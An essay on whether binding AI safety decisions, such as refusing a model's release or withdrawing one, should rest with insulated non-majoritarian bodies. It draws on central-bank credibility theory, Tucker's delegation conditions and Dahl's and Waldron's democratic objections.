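# Should binding AI safety decisions be insulated from majority opinion?

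## What does it mean to insulate a decision from the majority?

In a democracy, voters choose representatives, who make the laws and direct the officials who carry them out. A citizen can trace most of the state's decisions back to an election. But every modern democracy deliberately shields some decisions from this control. A central bank raises interest rates shortly before an election, when the government would much rather it waited. A constitutional court strikes down a law that parliament passed by a wide margin. A medicines regulator refuses to approve a drug that patients are asking for. Most voters may dislike these decisions, but in the short run neither they nor the politicians they elected can do much about them.

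Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether to insulate another set of decisions from the majority. Some decisions about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are costly and contested, such as forbidding a company to release a model or ordering it to switch off one that people already use. Whoever has the power to give such orders will sometimes have to use it against the wishes of most of the public. That power could belong to a minister who faces re-election or to a body that legislators have set up to withstand public pressure.

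### Bodies outside the electoral chain

Political scientists call bodies of this second sort non-majoritarian institutions, or, more plainly, insulated bodies. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) gives the usual definition. An insulated body holds specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and is "neither directly elected by the people, nor directly managed by elected officials".

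An insulated body must have both the power to make binding decisions and independence from direct political control. The European Central Bank and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court qualify, as does a safety regulator such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which can order an employer to stop dangerous work. A university institute that publishes warnings about dangerous products doesn't qualify, however independent its staff, because nobody has to obey it. A department under a minister's direct control doesn't qualify either, even if it has the relevant expertise.

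The stakes of decisions insulated from the majority can be very large. Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, describe how Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised in a speech in the summer of 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, which was in danger. Markets calmed at once. From 2015 the bank bought 60 to 80 billion euros of government bonds and other assets a month, well over a trillion in total, and no electorate voted on the programme.

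Insulated bodies get their powers by delegation, a formal decision in public law that moves authority to them from elected politicians or from officials whom those politicians manage. The same law normally sets a mandate, meaning the goal the body must pursue and the limits on what it may do. Draghi's promise began with the words "within our mandate", and the European Central Bank's mandate is above all to keep prices stable.

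A legislature can usually take back power it has delegated. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that the independence of national central banks and regulators generally rests on ordinary legislation, so a parliament can reverse their choices or end their independence if they remain in conflict with the concerns of political majorities. The Bank of England gained its independence almost overnight in 1997, without a promise in the governing party's manifesto, and a later parliament could presumably remove it about as fast. For most bodies, insulation therefore slows a majority down and makes it act openly, by passing a new law. The exceptions are bodies protected by a constitution or treaty, such as the European Central Bank, whose mandate can be changed only if every member state of the European Union agrees.

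### How a body is shielded

Insulation is the set of rules that shield a body from pressure. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe the features researchers score to measure a regulator's formal independence. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, gathered data on 50 such features across 321 US federal agencies. The table lists the main ones.

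| Feature | Weaker insulation | Stronger insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | One minister chooses freely | Several institutions share the choice, or the law demands expertise or party balance |
| Term of office | Short and renewable | Long and non-renewable, with members' terms ending in different years |
| Dismissal | At a politician's pleasure | Only for causes that the law states, such as misconduct ("removal protection") |
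| Money | An annual vote in the legislature | Fees or other income of the body's own |
| Instructions | A minister may direct the work | The law forbids routine instructions |
| Override | A minister can set a decision aside | Only a court, a new statute or a constitutional amendment can |

American lawyers have focused mostly on the dismissal of officials. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to resign because he wanted to choose his own commissioners. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him. In 1935 the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that a president may not remove, for political reasons, the heads of agencies structured like the FTC. The rule came before the Court again in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about President Trump's dismissal of another FTC commissioner.

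Selin's data suggest that removal protection alone is a poor test of an agency's independence. When she wrote, the Federal Communications Commission's statute did not protect its members from removal, yet scholars and officials routinely called the commission independent. Six bureaus inside cabinet departments did have removal protection. An agency whose heads have this protection may still have to send its budget and major rules to the White House for review. Selin therefore scores agencies on two scales, one for limits on who may lead the agency and one for limits on political review of its decisions.

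So insulation is a matter of degree, and it has to be weighed against the powers that it protects. Thatcher and Stone Sweet do this with what they call the zone of discretion:

*zone of discretion = powers delegated to the body − controls that politicians keep over it*

Nobody can do the subtraction with real numbers, but it is useful for identifying two cases that the word "independent" obscures. A board that can only give advice has little discretion, even if nobody can dismiss its members. A regulator with sweeping powers also has little discretion if a minister can cancel its orders. Constitutional courts and central banks have the widest zones of discretion. Regulators have narrower ones because politicians vote on their budgets every year and can undo their decisions by ordinary law, or sometimes by ministerial order.

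Safety regulators tend to be less independent than other regulators. In Gilardi and Maggetti's scores for European countries, the authorities for energy, telecoms and finance are fairly uniformly more independent on paper than those for food safety and the environment, with medicines regulators scattered in between. The US Food and Drug Administration appears on many lists of independent agencies, including theirs, although it is part of a cabinet department and the president can dismiss its head at will. Shielding AI safety decisions as thoroughly as interest rates would give them more protection than most safety regulators have ever had.

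A regulator's independence on paper is also a poor predictor of its independence in practice. Maggetti compared the two for 16 regulators and found that independence on paper accounted for about five per cent of the variation in practice, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sixteen cases are too few to settle much, but the mismatch ran in both directions. Germany's financial regulator scored higher in practice than its statute would suggest, and Sweden's scored lower.

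### Shielded from whom?

A body can need protection from passing public opinion, from elected politicians and from the industry it regulates, and protection from one doesn't guarantee protection from the others. In the many American states that elect their judges, voters can remove a judge over an unwelcome ruling, but the governor cannot. A senator with a six-year term is partly protected from passing public opinion but is still a politician. A safety office controlled by a minister might still have strict rules against taking jobs or money from the firms it inspects.

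Scholars of regulation worry most about a body that companies can influence but politicians cannot. They call the problem capture, which means that a regulator favours the interests of those it regulates. Some of the devices in the table can make capture worse. A regulator funded by company fees scores higher for independence from the government, but the fees give it a financial tie to the industry. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore measure independence from industry separately, using factors such as how often staff move between the regulator and the firms, how often the two sides meet, and whether the regulator has enough money and people to do its work.

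Who sits on a board matters too. Bovens and Schillemans cite a study by Van Veen of four Dutch regulators, which had tried to make their boards represent the people with a stake in their work. Up to a third of the members came from the regulated field, and all of these had worked for companies or other providers, none for consumers or patients.

Legislators can put more than one kind of protection in the same clause. According to Selin, the statute for the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board allows no more than three members from one political party. It also requires the president to choose civilians who are respected experts in nuclear safety and have no significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors.

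### The right to decide, and the belief in that right

Critics of insulated bodies often call them illegitimate, a word with several meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Author's Response*, a reply to critics of his book on the US Supreme Court, the legal scholar Fallon (2020) distinguishes three.

Moral legitimacy is the right to decide. A morally legitimate decision deserves respect, and usually obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. Legal validity, which Fallon calls "legal legitimacy", depends mostly on whether the body had the legal power to make the decision and followed the required steps. Public acceptance, which scholars call sociological legitimacy, is the extent to which people believe a body has the right to decide, whether or not they are correct. Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which may have had a good deal of public acceptance in 1930s Germany but had no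 moral legitimacy.

Conversely, a legitimate decision can lack public acceptance. Suppose a medicines regulator hears from patients and the manufacturer, then withdraws a popular painkiller on good evidence that it damages the heart, under a statute that plainly gives it the power to do so. The order is legally valid and, on most accounts, morally legitimate. If most people still believe that the regulator had no right to make the choice for them, the order lacks public acceptance and may not last.

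People can also dislike an insulated body's decision and still accept its right to make it, like a patient who says "they got this wrong, but it was their call." Insulated bodies depend heavily on this kind of acceptance.

Philosophers and sociologists often mean different things by "legitimacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological use to Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its subjects believed in it. Most philosophers mean a justified right to rule, which no opinion poll can establish. Some theorists reject such a sharp distinction. David Beetham, whom the entry quotes, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it.

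### By the people, for the people, with the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two reasons why people should obey a collective decision that goes against their own wishes. Under what he calls input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, I should comply because the decision grew out of what citizens, including me, said they wanted. Under output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, I should comply because the decision deals with a problem that none of us could solve alone and serves our common interest.

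An insulated body has little input legitimacy by design, because nobody elected its members and its purpose is to stick to its decisions when voters or politicians want something else. In 1962, the legal scholar Alexander Bickel described the resulting problem for courts, where unelected judges overrule the people's representatives, as the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". Bovens and Schillemans extend it to central banks and other insulated bodies, which have to justify themselves mainly by their results. They think this works well enough while the economy is flourishing and the policies are uncontested, but call it a feeble foundation in a crisis.

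Thatcher and Stone Sweet see a deeper problem with relying on results, because people have to agree on what a good result is. A central bank that keeps inflation low may raise unemployment by doing so, and someone who has lost a job is entitled to ask who decided that this was success.

A third source of legitimacy is how a body reaches its decisions. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this "throughput" because it happens between input and output, and describes it as governing *with* the people. It covers whether a body works competently, answers for what it does, lets outsiders see its reasoning and hears the groups its decisions affect. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and the reverse, but that a fair process will hardly persuade the public to forgive bad results. She also argues that corrupt, biased or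 incompetent procedure discredits everything, however good the results. She was writing about the European Union, but the asymmetry is plausible for any body that lacks an electoral mandate.

How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it does to people. Scharpf (2003) argues that policies that interfere seriously with life, liberty or property, or offend deeply held values, need stronger justification than policies that leave almost everyone better off. A technical standard for plugs, for example, needs very little justification.

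### Binding AI safety decisions

Some decisions about AI are much more intrusive than a standard for plugs. A binding AI safety decision is an enforceable order about a powerful AI system, unlike advice, a voluntary test or a company's own promise. There are four main kinds, and each disadvantages different people.

- *Refusing release.* The developer and its investors lose the income they had counted on. Would-be users lose too, perhaps including patients whom the model's research could have helped, though none of them can know exactly what they missed.
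- *Withdrawing a model already in use.* Here the losers know who they are. They have built products, working habits or even attachments around the model, and it is suddenly gone, as when Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026 to comply with a directive from the Trump administration, an event that ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) covered.
- *Halting training.* The developer loses money and time, and its suppliers lose business. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may count itself, and the whole nation, among the losers.
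- *Setting the risk that a model may pose.* Such a limit applies to many models at once, and it can disappoint either side. If it is strict, developers and users pay for it in products they cannot sell or use. If it is lax, the cost falls on whoever would suffer in an accident, including people who never touch AI.

Because of that last possibility, insulation does not always favour caution. An insulated body can resist public pressure to stop new models, just as it can resist pressure to release them sooner.

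Some of the losers will also live in other countries. Scharpf noted that when Germany's central bank set interest rates to suit Germany, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the people who appointed the bank's leaders. An order about an AI model used worldwide also affects people abroad who had no vote, but on a larger scale, and so does a decision to let a risky model go ahead. A majority at home may therefore want the opposite of what most of the people affected want.

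Whether a body may keep such a decision in force when most people oppose it depends partly on what that opposition consists of. It could be a bad month in the polls, or a parliament's vote to change the law after debating the matter. Few defenders of insulated bodies would let one defy the statute that created it. The difficult case is in between, when a body has acted lawfully and within its mandate, most people have wanted its order reversed for some time, and the legislature has not reversed it.

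## When does a majority gain by tying its own hands?

A legislature that sets up an insulated body gives away some of its own power and some of the voters' power. Economists have two main explanations for why the voters might still be better off. First, some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them, and elected governments have trouble convincing people that they will. Second, politicians who want to keep their jobs sometimes do what is popular when they know it is wrong.

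### Promises that are hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can gain by binding itself in advance, because people decide what to do today partly by predicting how it will use its discretion tomorrow. Economists had long seen little reason for a government to bind itself. Fischer (1988), reviewing the debate over monetary policy, describes the argument that seemed to settle the matter, which was that if a rule would lead to good policy, a government with discretion could simply choose the same policy. That argument left out the effect of people's predictions.

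One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, because protecting them would cost too much, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build, and the government pays for the levees. It acted sensibly at every step and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

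Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, everyone else gains if anyone may copy it, but few people would pay for the research if they expected the government to allow copying.

The government in these examples lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the government can't break it or would be worse off if it did. This problem arises even though the government is neither stupid nor selfish. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since their policymaker weighs each decision's effects on the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's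 interests conflict.

### A point of inflation for nothing

Kydland and Prescott's most influential example was inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for employers, so they hire and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect, because it is already built into wages.

The usual way to write this down owes much to Robert Barro and David Gordon, two economists who developed the argument in 1983. The government chooses inflation so as to make the following loss as small as possible:

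*loss = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²*

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Surprise inflation produces extra output of b(π − πᵉ). The government would like extra output of k, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working as much as would be good for society. The weight λ is how much it cares about missing that output goal relative to how much it dislikes inflation.

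When the government acts, wages are already fixed, so it takes πᵉ as given. Differentiating the loss with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives its best choice:

*π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0*

People who understand the government's position will expect this choice. Expected and actual inflation are then equal, so there is no surprise, and *π = λbk*. With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2, inflation is 1 per cent and output does not rise. The table shows why the government cannot easily avoid this outcome.

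| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 4.50 |

Everyone prefers zero inflation, with a loss of 2, to 1 per cent inflation, with a loss of 3. But if people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government could cut its loss to 1.33 by breaking the promise. People know this, so they expect 1 per cent. Delivering zero would then cause a recession and a loss of 4.5, so the government delivers 1 per cent.

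A common complaint about this model is that real people don't forecast so well. Kydland and Prescott conceded that economists still disagreed about this, but argued that the problem arises even if people can predict policy only partly. The problem also doesn't depend on such a simple picture of the economy. Afrouzi, Halac and Rogoff, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, put a central bank that cannot commit itself into a standard modern model and found a large welfare loss.

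The weaker assumption is that k is above zero. A government that is content with normal output (k = 0) has no reason to create surprise inflation, and the formula then gives zero inflation even if the government's hands are not tied. So anyone extending the argument to another field has to say what the government will be tempted to do there, and who will act differently today because they expect it to give in.

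Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, thinks a majority can gain by tying its own hands in many fields. He argues that elected governments' policies always lack some credibility because these governments hold power for a limited time and cannot bind their successors. His clearest case, in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), is a water or power company. Once the company has built its pipes or power stations, it cannot move them, and politicians may be tempted to hold prices below cost to please its customers, who are also voters. A company that foresees this will invest too little. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states moved utility regulation from city governments to state commissions. Some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from imposing terms that would scare off investors.

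The same reasoning changed central banking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s to this research. Whether central bank independence lowers inflation in practice is an empirical question.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

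If the government cares too much about output when it makes decisions, one remedy is to let somebody else decide. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes a central banker who gives "too large" a weight to stable inflation compared with what society wants, which means a smaller λ in the formula. If λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent and average output stays the same.

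Legislators will still complain about individual decisions, even when the majority is happy with the overall arrangement. In Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, once wages are fixed, Congress sincerely wishes that the central banker would set lower interest rates. It reappoints the banker anyway, because people expect less inflation next year if they know this banker will be in charge.

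The drawback is a loss of flexibility. Suppose a sudden rise in oil prices would cut output by 3 per cent. A banker with the public's priorities would let inflation rise by a point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 per cent. The banker with a λ of 0.1 lets inflation rise by only about 0.3 points, so output falls by 2.7 per cent and more people lose their jobs than the public would have chosen.

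The best choice of banker therefore depends on how large such shocks are. If output shocks of 3 per cent in either direction are equally likely, the public's average loss is 6.0 under a banker who shares its priorities, 5.5 under one with a λ of 0.25, and 6.5 under one who cares only about inflation. A banker who cares only about inflation can thus leave the public worse off than one who shares its priorities, which is why Rogoff's ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

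A constitutional rule would be even more rigid. Rogoff doubts that anyone could foresee and provide for every kind of shock, and a vague escape clause would be easy to abuse.

A later proposal relies more on the bank's mandate and less on the banker's temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, by the economist Lars Svensson, proposes that the legislature set the bank's inflation target below the rate society wants, by exactly the amount that inflation is expected to overshoot the target. In the example, a banker with the public's own priorities and a target of minus 1 per cent would deliver zero inflation on average and still cushion shocks as the public would like. The public's average loss falls to 5.0. Svensson gets this result only when shocks to output die out quickly. It also requires the banker to take the target seriously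 even though the legislators who set it would be glad to see it missed.

### What stops the government from overruling its delegate?

In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegation only relocates the commitment problem, because a government tempted to break its promise about inflation will be just as tempted to break its promise to leave the central bank alone. Rogoff had discussed a similar view in 1986, that the central bank is a "mere veil" for the government, which will overrule it as soon as the two truly disagree. He wrote that one could not dismiss this view lightly.

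Rogoff's main answer is that legislatures are slow, because changing the law takes committee hearings, debates and votes. If surprise inflation helps only for a short time, a delay of some months may outlast the temptation, even though the legislature could eventually revoke the bank's independence. But Rogoff notes that if all the legislators wanted to reverse a decision, none of them would use their procedural rights to delay the reversal. A central bank has natural allies in savers and lenders, whose money loses value when prices rise. An insulated body whose decisions benefit no particular group would have fewer allies to defend it.

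A government may also keep its word to protect its reputation. In the example, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 0.67 once but loses 1 in every later period in which people expect inflation. Barro and Gordon showed that a government that cares enough about the future will keep its promise even without an independent bank, but one that faces an election next month may not. Officials with long terms have more reason to care about the future, which is an argument for long terms. Rogoff considers reputation fragile because it depends on what the public believes, but he also finds it plausible that all rules ultimately rest on reputation alone. Even a constitution lasts only as long as people think abandoning it would leave them worse off.

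Delegation can make a promise harder to break, but McCallum's objection shows that it can't make the promise unbreakable. The designer has to choose how much harder. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes Susanne Lohmann's 1992 version of Rogoff's model, in which the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

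Majone draws a similar conclusion for regulators. If politicians can interfere almost freely, delegation doesn't make a policy more credible, but if they can hardly interfere at, all the regulator may lose its legitimacy. His example is German merger control, where companies can ask the economics minister to allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has blocked. The minister must first obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission, and the minister's decision is public. Ministers have rarely used this power, though one did to let Daimler-Benz take over the aerospace company MBB.

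Time inconsistency explains why a majority might want protection against its own later temptations, but it gives no reason to bind people who never shared the majority's goal, or who have reconsidered and chosen a different one.

### Politicians who give voters what they ask for

Some decisions don't depend on anyone believing a promise. A minister may have to choose between a popular option and an unpopular one. The minister has studied the question and knows which is right, but voters don't know, and the election will come before they find out.

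Maskin and Tirole model this situation in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). They call officials who must face re-election "politicians" and those who need not "judges," though they mean "judges" to include most appointed officials. For a single decision, let *p* be the probability that the popular option is right, and *q* the probability that an official shares the public's interest, meaning that he or she wants what voters would want if they were fully informed.

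A politician who cares above all about re-election picks the popular option whatever the evidence, and so is right with probability *p*. An insulated official picks the option they prefer, and so is right with probability *q*. Insulation makes the right decision more likely when *q* is greater than *p*.

If the popular option on an issue is right 60 per cent of the time, politicians who pander will get 60 of every 100 such decisions right. Insulated officials will get 75 right if three-quarters of the people who might be appointed share the public's interest. But if the industry captures the appointments and that share drops to 55 per cent, the officials will get only 55 right, and the public would do better with the panderers or with a referendum. Expertise doesn't help, because officials with the wrong aims use it to pursue those aims.

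The full model has two decisions with an election in between, which gives voters a chance to remove bad officials. Politicians who are not desperate to stay in office follow their own views on the first decision. Voters then reject those who chose the unpopular option, because those politicians are somewhat more likely to have the wrong aims. With *q* at 0.75 and *p* at 0.60, these elected officials get an average of 1.54 of the two decisions right, slightly more than the 1.50 of an insulated official who stays throughout. Politicians who badly want to keep their jobs average only 1.35, because they pander on the first decision and voters learn nothing about them.

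If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the first decision was right, even a politician with bad aims does best by getting it right. But politicians have less reason than insulated officials to gather good information, since they may lose their jobs if they act on it. Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulation suits technical decisions when voters know little about them and the results are slow to appear. They also recommend it where the majority's wishes are very likely to seriously harm a minority.

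Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions to elected officials. They argue that an official deciding whether to go to war is thinking about a place in history and is less likely to choose whatever polls well. Elections can then remove bad officials without causing much pandering. If Maskin and Tirole are right, high stakes alone do not justify insulating AI safety decisions. But this depends on leaders caring how history will judge them, and a leader who expects to be out of office before the consequences arrive may care less.

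In their basic model, Maskin and Tirole also assume there is a right answer that all voters would accept if they knew the facts. There may be no such answer when people disagree about values, and Maskin and Tirole treat voters as already knowing a good deal about questions of basic values. The model leaves out campaign contributions and the way officials get their jobs, which determines *q*.

Pandering can be hard to recognise from the outside. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showing that households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their utility regulators. Those regulators may be protecting consumers from a monopoly, or winning votes by keeping prices too low to fund new power stations.

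### Which tasks should politicians keep?

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), compare politicians, who want enough votes to win the next election, with bureaucrats, who want a reputation for competence. They find that bureaucrats are the better choice for technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort, and for tasks where it is very uncertain whether the policymaker has the necessary ability.

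The 2004 working paper of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* has a longer list of what makes a task suitable for politicians:

- It needs little specialised ability compared with effort.
- The public may change its mind about what it wants, so flexibility is valuable.
- There is no problem of time inconsistency.
- No small but powerful group has a large stake in the outcome.
- Good policy means fitting several policies together and compensating those who lose.

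The point about powerful groups conflicts with the usual worry that companies will capture an independent regulator. But companies can influence politicians too, and those that fund campaigns may find an elected official easier to win over than an appointed one. Which is more open to their influence varies by industry and country.

In practice, politicians' own interests can affect what they delegate. Alesina and Tabellini observe that trade policy attracts campaign contributions and remains political. Monetary policy is risky, so governments hand it to central banks, which often serve as scapegoats when things go wrong. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, identify conditions under which handing a decision to an expert gives a politician "plausible deniability". The existence of an insulated body therefore doesn't prove that the public gains from it, since politicians may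 have wanted credit for acting without blame for the results.

### Efficiency and redistribution

Alesina and Tabellini find that whether politicians or bureaucrats should handle tasks that move money from some people to others depends on how precisely the legislature can instruct the bureaucrat. Majone is stricter. In his work on European regulation, he separates policies that aim at efficiency, which can in principle leave everybody better off, from redistribution, which makes some people better off by making others worse off. He argues that insulated bodies may handle efficiency, but only elected politicians should decide on redistribution, because experts have no special knowledge of who deserves to lose.

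Majone acknowledges that the two overlap. An environmental rule may destroy jobs, and a merger decision may reshape an industry. When such side effects are large, he says, they raise conflicts of values that elected politicians should resolve, by openly overriding the insulated body if necessary. He also warns that legislators can transfer their powers to such a body but not their legitimacy, and that this may be the greatest drawback of delegating.

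A deeper objection, made in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, is that there are many ways of promoting efficiency, and choosing among them is a job for a legislature rather than for experts. The article criticizes proposals to protect markets from government by constitutional law, but the point also applies to regulators. Two safety rules may both prevent more harm than they cost, yet put the costs on different people. Majone's distinction still helps to separate a rule with minor side effects from one whose main effect is to decide who pays, but most serious regulation lies between the two.

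### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned these arguments into a test that a legislature could apply. The test appears in his book *Unelected Power* (2018), and Money and Banking's essay on the book, *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, reprints it. Tucker would give a policy to an agency shielded from everyday politics only after wide public debate and if the policy meets all seven of these conditions.

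| Condition | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| 1. The legislature can specify the goal. | Otherwise the agency chooses its own goal, and nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. |
| 2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. | Binding people makes sense only when they have settled on what they want, and only for something that matters. |
| 3. There is a problem in committing credibly to a settled policy. | Without one, elected officials can take expert advice and decide for themselves. |
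| 4. The agency's tools can be confidently expected to work, and there are relevant experts outside the agency. | The agency must be able to deliver, and outsiders must be able to judge its work and suggest improvements. |
| 5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. | Those choices belong to people whom voters can remove. |
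| 6. The legislature's committees can oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the policy itself is working. | An agency can carry out a bad law well, and only the legislature can repair the law. |
| 7. Society can give the agency's leaders esteem or prestige that helps to bind them to the goal. | Officials need a personal reason to keep the promise when breaking it would be easier. |

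The condition about commitment rules out the most decisions. Tucker rejects the old argument that technical subjects need independent experts, because experts can advise a minister who then decides. Majone makes the same point with tax law, which elected politicians write in great detail even though it is among the most technical areas of policy. Tucker is stricter than Maskin and Tirole, who argue that technical difficulty is itself a reason for insulation because a politician has less to gain from learning the facts.

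Tucker's condition about esteem answers part of McCallum's objection. A central banker who wants to be remembered for beating inflation has something to lose by giving in. This explains why the delegate might keep the promise, but the legislature can still change the law.

Tucker adds rules for the design of an agency that passes the test. Besides the usual long, staggered terms and shared appointments, he wants decisions made by a committee whose members have equal votes. If politicians can override its decisions, the statute should say so, and they should have to do it openly. The agency should not create criminal offences or impose ruinous fines. In a disaster, only elected politicians may extend its powers.

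Money and Banking applied the conditions to three American financial agencies. For most of its history, the Securities and Exchange Commission enforced rules on disclosure and fraud, which involved no serious commitment problem, and Congress has kept tighter control of its budget than of the Federal Reserve's. After the 2008 financial crisis, the commission also had to help prevent the next crisis. That task does require commitment, because politicians benefit from a boom while it lasts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau met the conditions less well. Its field is politically contentious and neither its policies nor its tools were settled, yet it had more financial independence than almost any other agency. Tucker himself cites it as a case of too much delegation.

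The Federal Reserve, the standard example of justified independence, doesn't fully pass either. It has several goals with no set priority among them. The large asset purchases it began in the crisis are less well understood than ordinary interest-rate policy and may redistribute more wealth. Money and Banking still supports the Fed's independence because of the time-inconsistency argument, but recommends clearer limits on the newer powers.

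That is a sensible judgement, but it treats the conditions as considerations to weigh, whereas Tucker presents them as requirements. Words such as "reasonably stable" and "big choices" allow either reading. The strict reading would rule out many existing bodies, perhaps including some central banks. Under the looser reading, a strong enough commitment problem can excuse a failure to meet other conditions, and somebody has to decide how strong it must be. Tucker's demand for wide public debate before any delegation gives that decision to the public and its representatives.

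## By what right could an unelected body overrule most people?

The economic case for limiting what a majority can decide assumes that people share the goal. A citizen who doesn't share it, or who thinks the officials have misjudged what matters, can still ask why a few appointed people should have more say than millions of voters. Political philosophers have mostly argued about this using the examples of constitutional courts, which can overrule even a parliament, and nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill more people than a mistake in any other decision a state makes.

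### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato's *Republic* proposes giving power to a small class of people trained in wisdom and virtue. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) called this idea guardianship and tested it on nuclear weapons, because few policies are so complicated and none could harm so many people. Although he had written in a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", he thought guardians would be worse.

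Guardians would need to know which ends are worth pursuing and how to achieve them, and they would have to put the public good before their own. Nuclear experts have no special claim to know which ends are worth pursuing. Nuclear policy requires deciding whether threatening to kill millions of civilians is an acceptable way to prevent a war, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals are not trained in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

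Technical knowledge doesn't settle the rest, because nearly every important policy is a choice between risks. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so calculating the average doesn't show which is better. Most people prefer the first, but they switch to the second when the experimenters word the same options differently, and sophisticated people switch as often as naive ones.

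He then imagines two nuclear strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding war for ever, but if war came, it would kill almost every American. The second makes war much more likely, but the war would kill only about a quarter of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second. Each strategy would kill about a tenth of the population on average. An expert may know better than a voter whether the 10 per cent should really be 5 or 20, but expert knowledge can't settle whether a country should prefer a small chance of being wiped out to a larger chance of losing a quarter of its people.

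Dahl also doubted the experts' practical judgement. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North America's air defences had no reliable emergency power supply.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it supports guardianship only if somebody can identify those people and remove the ones who turn out badly. Dahl knew of no regime that had found a satisfactory way to do either. His argument that a people learns from its own mistakes is weaker, because nobody would learn much from an all-out nuclear war.

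Dahl was criticizing guardianship, a more extreme arrangement than a central bank. Under guardianship, he wrote, the people give up their authority permanently rather than delegate it, and can recover it only by revolution. A regulator that parliament can abolish is not a guardian in this sense, but courts that can overrule a legislature come closer. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and Its Critics*, called these courts "quasi guardians" and warned that the more rights they protect, the more lawmaking they take over.

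### An equal say

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who has lost a public argument about rights and asks why she should accept the result. An elected legislature can reasonably answer that millions of people could make the same complaint, and that elections give each of them the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else.

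The US Supreme Court has a much weaker claim to speak for the public than legislators do. An elected president nominated its nine justices and elected senators confirmed them, but legislators must regularly go back to the voters. The justices also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, five to four if necessary. Majority voting is fair among people who have a right to an equal part in a decision, but Waldron thinks justices, who represent nobody, have no such right.

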